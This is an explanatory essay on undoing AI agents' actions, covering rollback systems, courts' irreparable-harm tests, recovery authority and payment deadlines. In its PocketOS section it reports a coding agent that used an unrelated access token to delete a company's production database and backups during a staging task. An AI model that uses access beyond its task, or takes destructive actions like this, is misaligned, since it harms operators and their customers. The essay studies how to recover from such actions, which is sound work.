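When every request was approved, holding effects back lengthened the average workflow from 26 seconds to 31, including the wait for approval. The 45 workflows averaged one approval request each, which is far less tiring than a prompt for every command. On two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

Cordon cannot postpone an action whose result the agent needs. The hotel agent could leave its email in the outbox, but it has to charge the card to find out whether the bank accepts the charge, and it can't confirm anything until it knows. Cordon's protection also ends once it releases an action. After a crash, it resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the case for a person to sort out. Cordon does not cover tools it cannot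 observe, such as some plugins.

### Recording actions and compensating afterwards

SagaLLM and RAC let the agent act at once, but they prepare a way to reverse its actions. In SagaLLM, language models draft a plan, the user approves it, and the system turns it into a saga. The worked example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a $5,000 budget, with five bookings, each with a cancellation as its compensation. The system uses a map of dependencies to cancel only the bookings that a failure affects.

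The experiments did not fully test this design. Chang and Geng gave language models from early 2025 four scheduling puzzles, two of which introduced a surprise halfway through. In one puzzle, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident triples the travel time to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1 sent a driver to the airport at 1:00, although in the original plan he had already arrived there by 12:40. A model that misstates past events like this cannot be trusted to work out which actions need compensating, which is a good reason to keep the record outside the model. The paper describes how SagaLLM would handle the puzzles but gives no success rates, and the puzzles contained no bookings to cancel.

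RAC logs every tool call and makes no plan in advance. When a call fails, it retries if the fault looks temporary, and then has a language model look for an alternative tool. If both fail, it compensates for everything the agent has done, starting with the latest action, and adds a report to the agent's context. The agent therefore knows, for example, that its flight booking no longer exists, which it would not know after a silent rollback.

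Perera and colleagues compared RAC with an ordinary agent, with the same agent plus written instructions on recovery, and with SagaLLM. On simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97 percent of cases and the ordinary agent in 82 percent. Handing the customer to a human without leaving stray effects also counted as success, which can inflate a cautious system's score. On telecom tasks, SagaLLM succeeded 100 percent of the time but completed only 2 percent of the tasks itself, while RAC completed 99 percent.

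The more revealing tests involved failures that the instructions didn't mention. The researchers ran each problem three times.

| Problem | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Machines break down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

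SagaLLM struggled because each unexpected event invalidated its plan. In an extra run on the second problem, without limits, it replanned ten times and made 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. Automatic undo can evidently cause damage itself if nobody limits how often it runs. However, the comparison may understate how well SagaLLM works, because Perera and colleagues couldn't get the original code to run and repaired it themselves.

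The flight problem is the most direct test of a saga, because the agent must cancel two successful bookings after the third fails. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none of three with GPT-5.4, a stronger model. All the other approaches also failed with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues suspect that hallucinations caused the failures. RAC relied on a language model to match each tool with its reverse, and they report no runs of this problem with pairs written by a person. Three runs prove little, but they give no reason to let a model improvise the compensations.

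### When the user changes the task midway

An agent may also need to reverse part of a task when nothing has failed but the user has changed the instructions. Zhai and colleagues propose a rule for this called earliest-conflict rollback. The system finds the agent's earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. It keeps everything before that action, reverses that action and everything after it as far as possible, and replans from there.

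In one test run, an agent had done eight steps of research and drafting and sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. Under the rule, the agent kept the eight steps and compensated for the proposal. With a rival method that restarted from scratch, the agent discarded all nine steps and reached its step limit before finishing.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the rule is the cheapest choice under three assumptions:

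- The work up to a given point fits the new instructions exactly when every compensable or irreversible action in it does.
- Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
- Going back further never wastes less work.

If the first conflict is at action *i*, the system has to return to one of the points 0, 1, …, *i* − 1. Both costs stay the same or rise as it goes further back, so no point is better than *i* − 1.

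The proof compares only cuts at a single point. Suppose the agent had also booked a photographer after sending the proposal, and the user still wants one at the barbecue. Following the rule, the agent would cancel the photographer and book one again, perhaps for a fee, while a person would leave the booking alone. The published procedure also compensates for actions from earliest to latest, the reverse of a saga's order. This could cause trouble when later actions depend on earlier ones.

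The main experiment comprised 1,008 runs of a DeepSeek-V3 agent, 144 for each method.

| Method | Average quality (1 to 5) | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Agent knows the new instructions from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Restart from scratch | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Earliest-conflict rollback | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Continue with the new instructions, reversing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the new instructions | 1.99 | 0 |

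The rule therefore produced work of about the same quality as a restart and discarded about a fifteenth as many steps. Much of that saving comes from the test's set-up. The new instructions arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and directly contradicted it, so the agent rarely had more than one action to reverse. The rule's runs also used more text than the restarts, so it didn't save computing.

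The evidence that reversing helped at all is weaker than it looks from the averages. When Zhai and colleagues split the results by the share of tools whose effects are easy to undo, continuing without any reversal did at least as well as the rule at three of the four levels. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the rule scored 2.07 and ignoring the new instructions scored 2.08. After reversing an action, the agent still has to plan sensibly from the state that remains.

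### Tools without a declared reverse

A saga depends on its designer knowing every step in advance and writing a compensation for each. The comparison with databases is therefore weaker for agents, which choose their steps as they go, often using tools that somebody else built for other purposes. Sun and colleagues add that an agent discovers which files and services it needs only as it works, so the system cannot always predict whether two agents will interfere with each other.

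Their own system avoids part of the difficulty by handling only data analysis. It treats each round of exploring, running code and checking the result as a transaction, and discards the round if the check fails. This improved task performance by 10.6 percent over the best competing agents. The method suits analysis because a failed round mostly leaves files in a workspace, which the system can exclude from the next version. It would offer little help to an agent that mainly writes to customers.

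Other systems have similar restrictions. According to *AgentRewind* (2026), one earlier rollback method for agents needs an environment it can replay, another works only for web browsing, and a third needs tasks with an explicit structure and marked recovery points. *AgentRewind* restores the agent's context and environment together, and carries over a memory of failed attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat them.

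A company can narrow the gap by buying tools that make recovery easier. Zhai and colleagues argue that better planning cannot remove the consequences of an action already taken, and that the remedy is to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function to a booking service. Similarly, a payment tool that offers refunds and accepts idempotency keys is safer for the same agent to use than one that can only take payments.

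Such provisions seem to be rare for now. Of the 435 works Ding and colleagues examined on agents that keep information between sessions, only 27 described any mechanism for rollback. The collection includes benchmarks and background studies, which wouldn't be expected to describe one, so the share among working systems is probably higher than 6 percent. But the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, which may have raised the share, and their count combines correcting an agent's stored memory, backing out of a half-finished task and reversing an effect on the outside world. They judge the last of these to be the rarest. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery succeeded after an agent's stored information had been corrupted, or what resources it took.

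## Asking what harm would remain, as courts do

A reverse operation can work as designed and still leave someone worse off. If the hotel refunds the guest's 400 dollars after a week, the card balance is right again, but the guest may have missed a rent payment by then. When someone asks for a preliminary injunction, judges have long had to decide which losses a later remedy can make good.

A preliminary injunction is a court order that makes a party do something, or stop doing it, until the trial. The judge must grant or refuse it before knowing who is right, and so may fail to prevent a wrong to the applicant or may hold back someone who was doing nothing wrong. Either mistake matters less if a payment after the trial can correct it. Judges therefore look for irreparable harm, harm that no later remedy, usually money, could adequately make good. Lichtman's *Irreparable benefits* describes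 the aim as minimising the court's own irreversible errors.

### The four factors

US federal courts take their test from Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008). An applicant must show that:

1. the applicant is likely to win at trial;
2. the applicant is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
3. the balance of hardship between the parties favours the order;
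4. the order is in the public interest.

The case concerned the US Navy's use of sonar to train crews off southern California to find submarines. Environmental groups argued that the sound injured whales and dolphins. The lower courts ordered the Navy, among other things, to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. They held that applicants with a strong case needed to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Roberts called this too lenient and required applicants to show that the harm was likely.

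The stricter standard did not decide the case, though. The trial judge had found irreparable harm to a "near certainty", and the appeals court had counted 564 physical injuries to marine mammals in the Navy's own estimates. Roberts lifted the two restrictions the Navy had challenged because the need for trained crews outweighed the harm, even if it was irreparable. Irreparable harm is therefore necessary for an injunction but not sufficient.

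Roberts also thought it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years, so this was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. Few tasks that companies now give AI agents have a record like that.

### Why money, time and effort rarely count

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a probationary government employee was told she would lose her job in nine days. She asked to keep it while she appealed, saying she would otherwise lose income and be humiliated in front of her colleagues. The Court held that a temporary loss of income is not usually irreparable if the person can recover it later, and a statute entitled her to full back pay if she won. It thought a ruling in her favour would also repair her reputation. A lack of savings or difficulty finding other work would not change the result, "however severely" it affected her, although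 the Court left room for an exception in a "genuinely extraordinary situation".

Back pay replaces wages, but it doesn't return a flat the employee lost because she couldn't pay the rent. The Court had other reasons for setting such a high standard, including a long-standing reluctance to interfere in how the government manages its staff, so *Sampson* is better evidence of when judges will intervene than of how much people suffer.

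The D.C. Circuit's *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1985) set out the rules more generally. Gas pipeline companies wanted the court to suspend a regulator's orders that freed their customers from paying for gas they did not take. The court required harm that was "both certain and great", imminent, and a direct result of the orders. Losses of money, time and energy were not enough, however large, if a remedy would probably be available later. A recoverable loss could count only if it threatened the existence of the business.

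The pipeline companies' argument depended on a chain of guesses. Customers might buy less gas, the companies might find no other buyers, they might owe their own suppliers for gas they hadn't taken, and they might never recover those payments. They could not name a pipeline company that had ever forfeited such a payment. The D.C. Circuit wanted proof that the harm had happened before and was likely to recur, or that it was certain to happen soon. An overseer could demand the same kind of proof from anyone who predicts that an agent's mistake would be a disaster or would be easy to fix.

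### Losses that money cannot replace

Money is a poor remedy when nobody can price the loss or buy a replacement. It can't cure an injured patient or make a company's formula secret again once competitors have learned it. The law has traditionally treated each piece of land as unique, so a buyer who loses a particular house has lost more than its market value. Reputation is harder to classify. A favourable ruling might clear an employee's name, as the judges in *Sampson* supposed, but it won't necessarily bring back a shop's customers.

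A missed opportunity can also be irreparable. In a case before the D.C. Circuit (2022), a regulator had revoked an authorisation that the energy company NTE needed for an auction of future electricity capacity. The court suspended the revocation three days before the auction. The regulator could have reinstated the authorisation at any time, but doing so after the auction would have been too late for NTE to take part.

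Judges do not claim to have a complete list of irreparable harms. In *Morgan v. Fletcher* (1975), an appeals court called concepts such as irreparable injury "incapable of precise definition" and dependent on the circumstances. Anyone classifying an agent's actions has the same difficulty, because a $400 charge may be trivial to one guest and ruinous to another.

### Money that nobody can get back

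The rule about money assumes that someone will be able and obliged to pay it back. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Education et al. v. California et al* (2025), this was true for only one side. The department had cancelled more than 100 grants for training teachers. Eight states sued, and a trial judge temporarily ordered the department to keep paying. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the order, mainly because it thought the trial judge probably lacked the power to order the payments.

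The majority also compared the two sides' losses. The department said it was unlikely to recover the money once it had paid. No recipient had promised to return it, and the judge had not required a deposit. The states could sue later for any money the department had wrongly withheld. The majority understood the states to say they could afford to keep the programmes running in the meantime, and reasoned that if they closed the programmes anyway, they would be causing the harm themselves.

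The dissenting justices disputed these facts. Justice Kagan pointed out that the states had consistently said the cuts were already forcing them to scale back teacher training. Justice Jackson saw no evidence that recipients had rushed to withdraw the remaining $65 million. Amy Howe reported that Jackson also said the government had ways to recover the money if they did.

The justices were arguing about the same dollars, and whether the loss was reparable depended on who held the money and whether they could be made to return it. If an agent overpays an established supplier, the loss is probably reparable, but it may not be if the agent pays the same amount to a fraudster. Courts can sometimes order a recipient to return money, which helps only if somebody can find the recipient and the money.

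### Weighing both sides' losses

English courts follow the House of Lords' decision in American Cyanamid v Ethicon (1975), whose principles the Court of Appeal restated in 2025, according to Hill (2025), in *Commercial Injunction*. The steps, which 8 New Square's *Interim Injunctions Finding The Balance* also sets out, make the comparison between the parties explicit:

1. The court asks whether there is a serious question to be tried. If there isn't, it refuses the injunction.
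2. It asks whether money would adequately compensate the claimant for having to wait until trial, and whether the defendant could pay. If so, it normally refuses, however strong the claim.
3. If not, it asks whether money would adequately compensate the defendant for a mistaken injunction, and whether the claimant could pay. If so, the risk to the defendant is no reason to refuse.
4. If there is doubt about either side's compensation, it weighs the inconvenience to both. If the result is about even, it usually preserves the existing situation.

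Cyanamid held a patent on an absorbable surgical stitch and had won about 15 percent of the British market. Ethicon, which supplied most of the rest, was about to launch a competing stitch. An injunction would not close any factories or put anyone out of work, because Ethicon had not started selling. Without one, Cyanamid would lose its chance to build its market share before the patent expired. Once doctors and patients were used to Ethicon's stitch, Cyanamid might find it commercially impossible to take the product away from them, even after winning in court. The House of Lords restored the injunction.

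That last point applies to many changes that look reversible. If an agent switches a company to a new scheduling system, an administrator can switch it back, but after three months the staff may have built so much around the new system that nobody dares to.

John Leubsdorf, an American law professor, proposed in 1978 that courts minimise the expected irreparable loss, and Judge Richard Posner wrote the idea as a formula in 1986. Let *P* be the probability that the applicant will win at trial, *A* the applicant's irreparable loss if the court wrongly refuses the order, and *B* the other side's irreparable loss if the court wrongly grants it. The court should grant the order if

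*P* × *A* > (1 − *P*) × *B*.

The left side is the expected cost of refusing the order, and the right side is the expected cost of granting it. Suppose a company wants to stop a former partner from selling a product that may reveal the company's secret formula. A wrongful refusal would cost the company 900,000 dollars, of which it could recover 400,000 after the trial, so *A* is 500,000. A wrongful order would cost the partner 200,000 dollars that it could not recover.

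| Case | *P* | *A* (dollars) | *B* (dollars) | *P* × *A* | (1 − *P*) × *B* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair chance of winning | 0.4 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 120,000 | Grant |
| Weak case | 0.2 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 160,000 | Refuse |
| Strong case, but the company could recover its whole loss | 0.9 | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 20,000 | Refuse |

With a 40 percent chance of winning, the company gets its order even though it will probably lose the trial, because the two sides balance at *P* = *B* / (*A* + *B*), which is about 29 percent here. Even a company with a 90 percent chance gets no order if money will fully compensate it later.

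The formula is clearer than the law, which is unsettled on whether a very large loss can make up for a weak case. Roberts requires an applicant to establish all four factors, so under a strict reading it can't. Some appeals courts still allow the trade-off, and Justice Ginsburg argued for it in her dissent in *Winter*. The formula also assumes the losses are known. If a 900,000-dollar loss has a one in ten chance of occurring, a careful user would enter 90,000, but under *Winter* a judge would probably deny relief because the harm is merely possible.

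Courts can also reduce the uncompensated loss from a wrong order. In the United States, a judge normally requires the applicant to provide security, often called a bond, from which the other side can recover if the order turns out to have been wrong. If the company with the weak case deposits 150,000 dollars, its former partner has only 50,000 dollars of unprotected loss. The expected cost of granting the order then falls from 160,000 to 40,000 dollars, which makes granting it better than refusing, at an expected cost of 100,000 dollars.

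English courts get a similar result from the claimant's promise to pay damages, called a cross-undertaking. In *AstraZeneca v Glenmark* (2025), one drug company delayed a product launch until the hearing in return for such a promise from the other. A company that deploys agents could likewise set money aside for customers harmed by its agents. This would help with lost fees and wasted tickets, but it could not make a disclosed secret confidential again.

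### How often irreparability decides a case

Laycock (1990) argued in *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* that the rule hardly ever decides cases. Money rarely replaces exactly what a person has lost, so a judge who wants to grant an injunction can almost always call the harm irreparable. When judges refuse, they generally have some other reason, such as the burden on the defendant. Laycock was writing mainly about final injunctions, which courts issue after deciding who is right, and accepted that the rule matters more before trial.

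Later Supreme Court rulings suggest that the rule still has some force. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Court told judges not to grant injunctions automatically to patent holders who win, and the appeals court for patents later gave up its presumption of irreparable harm. DiSarro (2013) cites that ruling in arguing against such presumptions and doubts that they save courts much time. *The Supreme Court and the New Equity* (2015) counts eleven cases in which the Supreme Court entrenched the requirement that ordinary legal remedies, chiefly money, be inadequate.

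But stricter wording does not always change outcomes. The law blog Likelihood of Confusion discusses a review of copyright and trademark cases in the federal appeals court in New York after it adopted a stricter standard. The review found that the change generally made little practical difference, because applicants who showed they were likely to win could usually prove the other factors easily. Sidak's *Is Harm Ever Irreparable* asks whether harm in commercial disputes is ever irreparable, starting from the view that a contract is a promise to perform or pay damages.

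Irreparable harm mattered more in some of the preliminary cases above than in others. The pipeline companies lost solely because they showed none, and the lack of it was central to the employee's defeat in *Sampson*. In *Winter*, the harm to marine mammals made no difference to the outcome. Irreparability seems to work better for rejecting weak requests early than for deciding hard ones, and overseers should probably expect the same.

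### An AI shopping agent in court

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity tested these rules on an agent. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon's website for a user. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued in November 2025 under federal and California computer hacking laws.

On March 9, 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026) reports that she found all four factors for an injunction satisfied. Her finding of irreparable harm rested mainly on Perplexity's evident intention to continue accessing Amazon. According to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*, she relied on earlier decisions that continuing unauthorised access to protected computers can itself be irreparable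 harm.

Perplexity argued that it would lose its head start in AI shopping and its investment in Comet. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that Chesney gave these losses little weight because they came from conduct that was probably illegal. She also refused to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, a figure Perplexity had based on its own market value, because the evidence did not let her estimate the narrower loss of access to Amazon accounts.

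Her order would also have required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon customer data it had collected, a step that a later ruling could not reverse. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put the injunction on hold before it took effect.

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) relied mainly on Amazon being unlikely to win, a reason unrelated to irreparability. The hacking statute applies to someone who "accesses" a computer, and Smith concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

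Smith considered irreparable harm second and called it "a closer question". Chesney's finding had depended on a probable violation of the law. Without one, Amazon needed other evidence, and Smith found that evidence weak. Amazon said that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which could cost it customers' goodwill. Smith compared this with an earlier case in which customs officials had held up goods that a company had promised to new customers. Those customers would not get what they had ordered, whereas a slightly worse shopping experience was a more abstract harm, and users might not blame Amazon for an assistant they had chosen themselves. The evidence of security risks was also thin, because only one example involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

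Both judges' views of the harm largely followed their views of the law, much as Laycock would predict. The case also offers little guidance on reversing an agent's actions, because Smith did not consider whether shoppers could return badly chosen goods. He limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" on the evidence before the court and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways. In September the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

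### Applying the test to agents

Judges ask whether the injured person can recover from the loss. The answer can differ from the answer to the engineers' question, which is whether the earlier state can be restored.

| | A later remedy would make good the harm | No later remedy would make good the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can restore the state | An agent sets a price too high in a web shop. Staff change it back and refund the customers who overpaid. | An agent cancels a company's registration for an auction. Staff restore the registration the next day, but the auction is over. |
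| Nobody can restore the state | An agent has a machine drill a standard steel plate in the wrong place. The company buys another plate. | An agent posts a patient's diagnosis on a public website. Staff delete the page, but neighbours have read it. |

An overseer who looked only at the state would let the agent cancel the registration freely but make it ask before drilling the plate. Waghmare and Sufi's scale partly avoids this problem by including changes to access and availability in R3.

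Two habits of judges are worth adopting. One is to assess the loss from the injured person's perspective, which the definitions of compensation discussed earlier omit. An overseer should name the people a mistake would affect and ask what they would still have lost after the best available remedy. It makes sense to be more generous than the Supreme Court was in *Sampson*, since a company can easily take a customer's lack of savings into account.

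The other is to count the harm of holding back. In *Winter*, Roberts noted that the Navy could lose several days of training each time it shut down its sonar. Similarly, an agent guarding a company's network might notice at three in the morning that someone is copying customer files. If it blocks the account, it may lock out an honest employee until someone restores access. If it waits for approval, the files may be gone. Waiting is riskier here, although it looks cautious. Comparing the two expected losses, as the formula does, can also help decide when an agent should ask a person.

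Much of the courts' procedure doesn't transfer to agents. Judges hear both sides and take one case at a time. The Cyanamid application took three days before the first judge and another eight on appeal, while an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a session. Nobody represents the hotel guest when the agent is about to charge the card. The overseer has to consider the guest's interests in advance, for whole groups of similar calls, and past complaints are probably the best evidence of those interests.

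The courts' thresholds are also too demanding to apply to agents. Judges insist on likely harm because an injunction restrains a person or company that may have a right to act. An agent has no comparable right, and a short pause often does little harm. If there is a 2 percent chance that a deletion would destroy a patient's only scans, a judge might call the harm speculative, but an overseer has good reason to stop the agent and check. The rule about money, time and energy needs care because it depends on a remedy being available later, and employees who spend a weekend repairing an agent's mistake often have nobody to compensate them.

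### What would remain at the hotel

The hotel manager can now ask what each of the agent's four mistakes would still cost someone after the best available remedy.

If the booking change moved the guest to the wrong dates, another room and some money will usually make up for it, but not if the guest was coming for a daughter's wedding and every room in town is full. The hotel can easily repay the 400 dollars, and also a bank's overdraft fee if it asks about it. A missed rent payment is more serious, and the manager will hear of it only if the guest complains.

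Two emails in the same class, R4, can do different harm depending on what they say and who reads them. If the agent gives a guest the wrong date and the guest buys a train ticket because of it, the guest can ask the hotel to reimburse the fare. If the agent sends the email to the wrong address and tells a violent former partner where the guest will be staying, no payment would make up for the harm.

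The harm from deleting the storage volume depends on what it held. If it held temporary files that nobody needed, the deletion was harmless, even though it was permanent. If it held the only record of guests' allergies, the kitchen could ask future guests again, but a guest who relied on the old record might become seriously ill first. The manager therefore needs to find out what was on the volume even if nobody can restore it, because warning those guests could still prevent the worst of the harm.

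## Finding who can undo the action, and for how long

Every remedy the hotel manager has considered needs someone to carry it out. A copy of the deleted volume is no help if the cloud provider won't look for it, and the guest's bank will return the 400 dollars only if the guest complains before a deadline. An overseer needs to know who has recovery authority, which is the technical and legal power to reverse an action without anyone else's consent. The overseer also needs to know the undo window, which is the time during which the action can still be reversed or someone still has a right to have it reversed.

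### Five parties and four questions

Five kinds of party might reverse an agent's action, and the same four questions apply to each. These are typical answers:

| Party | Does it have the means? | Does it have the right? | Will it learn of the mistake in time? | Will it want to help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | If its tools include the reverse operation | Only within the permissions it was given | Often not, as agents tend to carry on after an error | Depends on its instructions and training |
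| Its user or operator | If they can reach the copies and credentials | Usually, for their own data and money | When someone checks the work or complains | Yes |
| The service provider | Often, through copies that customers can't reach | As far as its contract allows | Only if the customer reports it | Usually, though it may owe nothing |
| The counterparty, such as a customer or supplier | Often, by sending money back or agreeing to cancel | Yes, for its own side of the deal | It sees the transaction but may not see a mistake | Less likely if it gains from the mistake |
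| An outside authority, such as a bank, exchange or court | Yes, within its own system | Only on the grounds in its rules | Only if someone applies before the deadline | It applies its rules whether or not the result is kind |

Often no single party has a good answer to all four questions. Suppose an agent pays a supplier twice. The company notices the same day and has a right to the money, but it can't take it out of the supplier's account. The supplier could return it in a minute, but may be short of cash. A court could order repayment, perhaps a year later. It is true in all these cases that the payment can be reversed, but the company still doesn't know whether it can pay its staff on Friday.

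### The PocketOS deletion

A deletion in April 2026 shows how much can depend on a provider. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday, April 24, it was using a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an AI agent hit a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent looked for an access token, a code that lets software use a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway accepted it for any request. In nine seconds, the agent deleted the volume that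 held the live database, along with the backups, using a single request.

Crane then asked the agent to explain, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. Crane calls this a confession. A model's account of its own earlier behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, though a wrong guess would fit the events.

PocketOS had the right to its data and wanted it back, and Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the company lacked the means to recover it. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

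Railway did have the means to recover the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion its staff still could not tell Crane whether they could recover anything. Crane's public complaint drew millions of views, and on Sunday he announced that the data was back. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was restored within 30 minutes of the two making contact. The repair was apparently quick, but most of the outage passed before someone with the authority to order the repair took up the case.

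### Where the accounts conflict

It isn't clear when that half hour began. Crane later said that Cooper stepped in "the moment he found out". But in his original post, Crane wrote that he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted a shocked reply. In the same post, he complained that Cooper had not responded in public. Cooper may have seen the first message without realizing how serious it was, or Crane may have been describing two different kinds of response.

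The accounts also differ on how much data came back. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that the customer had all its data again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as "apparently in full". OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, records "significant data loss". An article stored as AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) predicted that the repair would take weeks. These two bleaker accounts match the situation before Sunday, so the later accounts are probably right that the deleted data was recovered. None of them explains how PocketOS merged the recovered data with whatever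 its customers had entered into the three-month-old copy in the meantime.

They also disagree about what happened to the backups. Crane thought they had been destroyed. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion had made them "look unavailable" in Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their systems, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site in case it loses a data centre. Cooper mentioned both kinds. The disaster backups seem the most likely source of the recovered data, but neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper said so outright. This made no difference to PocketOS at the time, because it could not reach either kind.

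Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on the company's help forum, that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same type of request, and asked for any copy Railway might have. A Railway employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and offered no recovery in that thread. Perhaps no copy of that volume existed, or perhaps Railway helped through another channel. If neither is true, the difference between the two cases was that millions of people had seen the PocketOS one. An overseer can't count on such attention in a recovery plan. A contract specifying which copies the provider holds, who can request them and how soon it must answer would be more dependable, and Crane now wants providers to publish such commitments.

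### What Railway changed

Railway already delayed deletions that customers made through its dashboard. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the steps:

1. Railway checks that the person is an administrator, and asks for a second proof of identity if the customer has set one up.
2. It marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the customer's administrators.
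3. If someone cancels within that time, it removes the mark and restores the volume.
4. If nobody cancels, it permanently destroys the data.

The delay applied to only one way of reaching the volume, and the agent's request went through an older route that lacked it. In the simplified code that Abdelwahab published, the software deletes a volume immediately unless the request asks for a delay. Anyone who tests an undo button on a web page should therefore check that undo also works for requests sent by software, since that is how agents usually act.

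After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, including those made by software, and began delaying the deletion of backups too. It also promised to show more clearly how much access each token gives. Crane had complained that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that tokens limited to one workspace or project already existed, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access because the set-up page didn't make the choice clear. The two disagree about how finely customers could limit a token to part of their systems, but neither describes a token that could only change web addresses.

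A 48-hour recovery window is far better than none, but it is short for a small company. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so under the new rule its window would have closed on Sunday afternoon, before staff who take weekends off returned to work.

A provider may also depend on another provider. In May 2026, Google Cloud took Railway itself offline by blocking its account, according to a note added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). In the original article, an Australian fund with 124 billion dollars would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it had not kept a backup with another company. At least one copy is worth keeping where neither the agent nor the main provider can delete it.

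### Wire transfers and card payments

For payments, the undo window often depends less on the mistake than on how the money moved. A wire transfer, which sends money directly from bank to bank, quickly becomes hard to reverse. Most of the US rules are in section 4A-211 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. New York's current text, which New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) sets out, took effect in part in June 2026. The sender's power shrinks as the payment advances:

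- Before a bank accepts the order, the sender can cancel it alone, provided the bank hears in time to act.
- After the sender's bank accepts it, the sender needs that bank's agreement, unless the payment system's rules allow cancellation without it. The bank must also cancel any order it has sent to the next bank.
- After the recipient's bank accepts it, agreement isn't enough. The payment must also have been unauthorised, or a mistake that duplicated an earlier payment, paid someone who wasn't entitled to the money or paid too much.

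Even in those cases, the recipient's bank can recover the money from its customer only as far as the law of mistake allows. If a bank agrees to try to cancel the payment, the sender must normally pay its expenses, including lawyers' fees, whether or not the cancellation works.

If the company and its bank have agreed on a security procedure, a cancellation must also pass that procedure unless the bank waives it. If the company has given the only credentials to its agent, a manager who telephones the bank might be unable to stop a payment the agent has just ordered.

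Someone who pays by credit card has much longer. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, a cardholder can dispute an unauthorised charge, or one for services not delivered as agreed, until 60 days after the card issuer sends the first statement showing it. The issuer must settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. The cardholder need not pay the disputed amount in the meantime. A separate federal rule gives people 60 days to report errors in many electronic payments from bank accounts, but Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* lists wire transfers among the exceptions.

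The card networks set their own deadlines for chargebacks, in which the cardholder's bank takes a payment back from the merchant. The *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* from Chargebacks911, a company that sells chargeback services, gives 120 days for most Visa disputes, including those about duplicate charges and wrong amounts. ClearSale's *Understanding Visa Chargeback Time Limits* explains that the period for a hotel booking starts on the scheduled date of the service. A guest who pays in January for a stay on July 1 could therefore still dispute the charge over a problem with the stay in late October.

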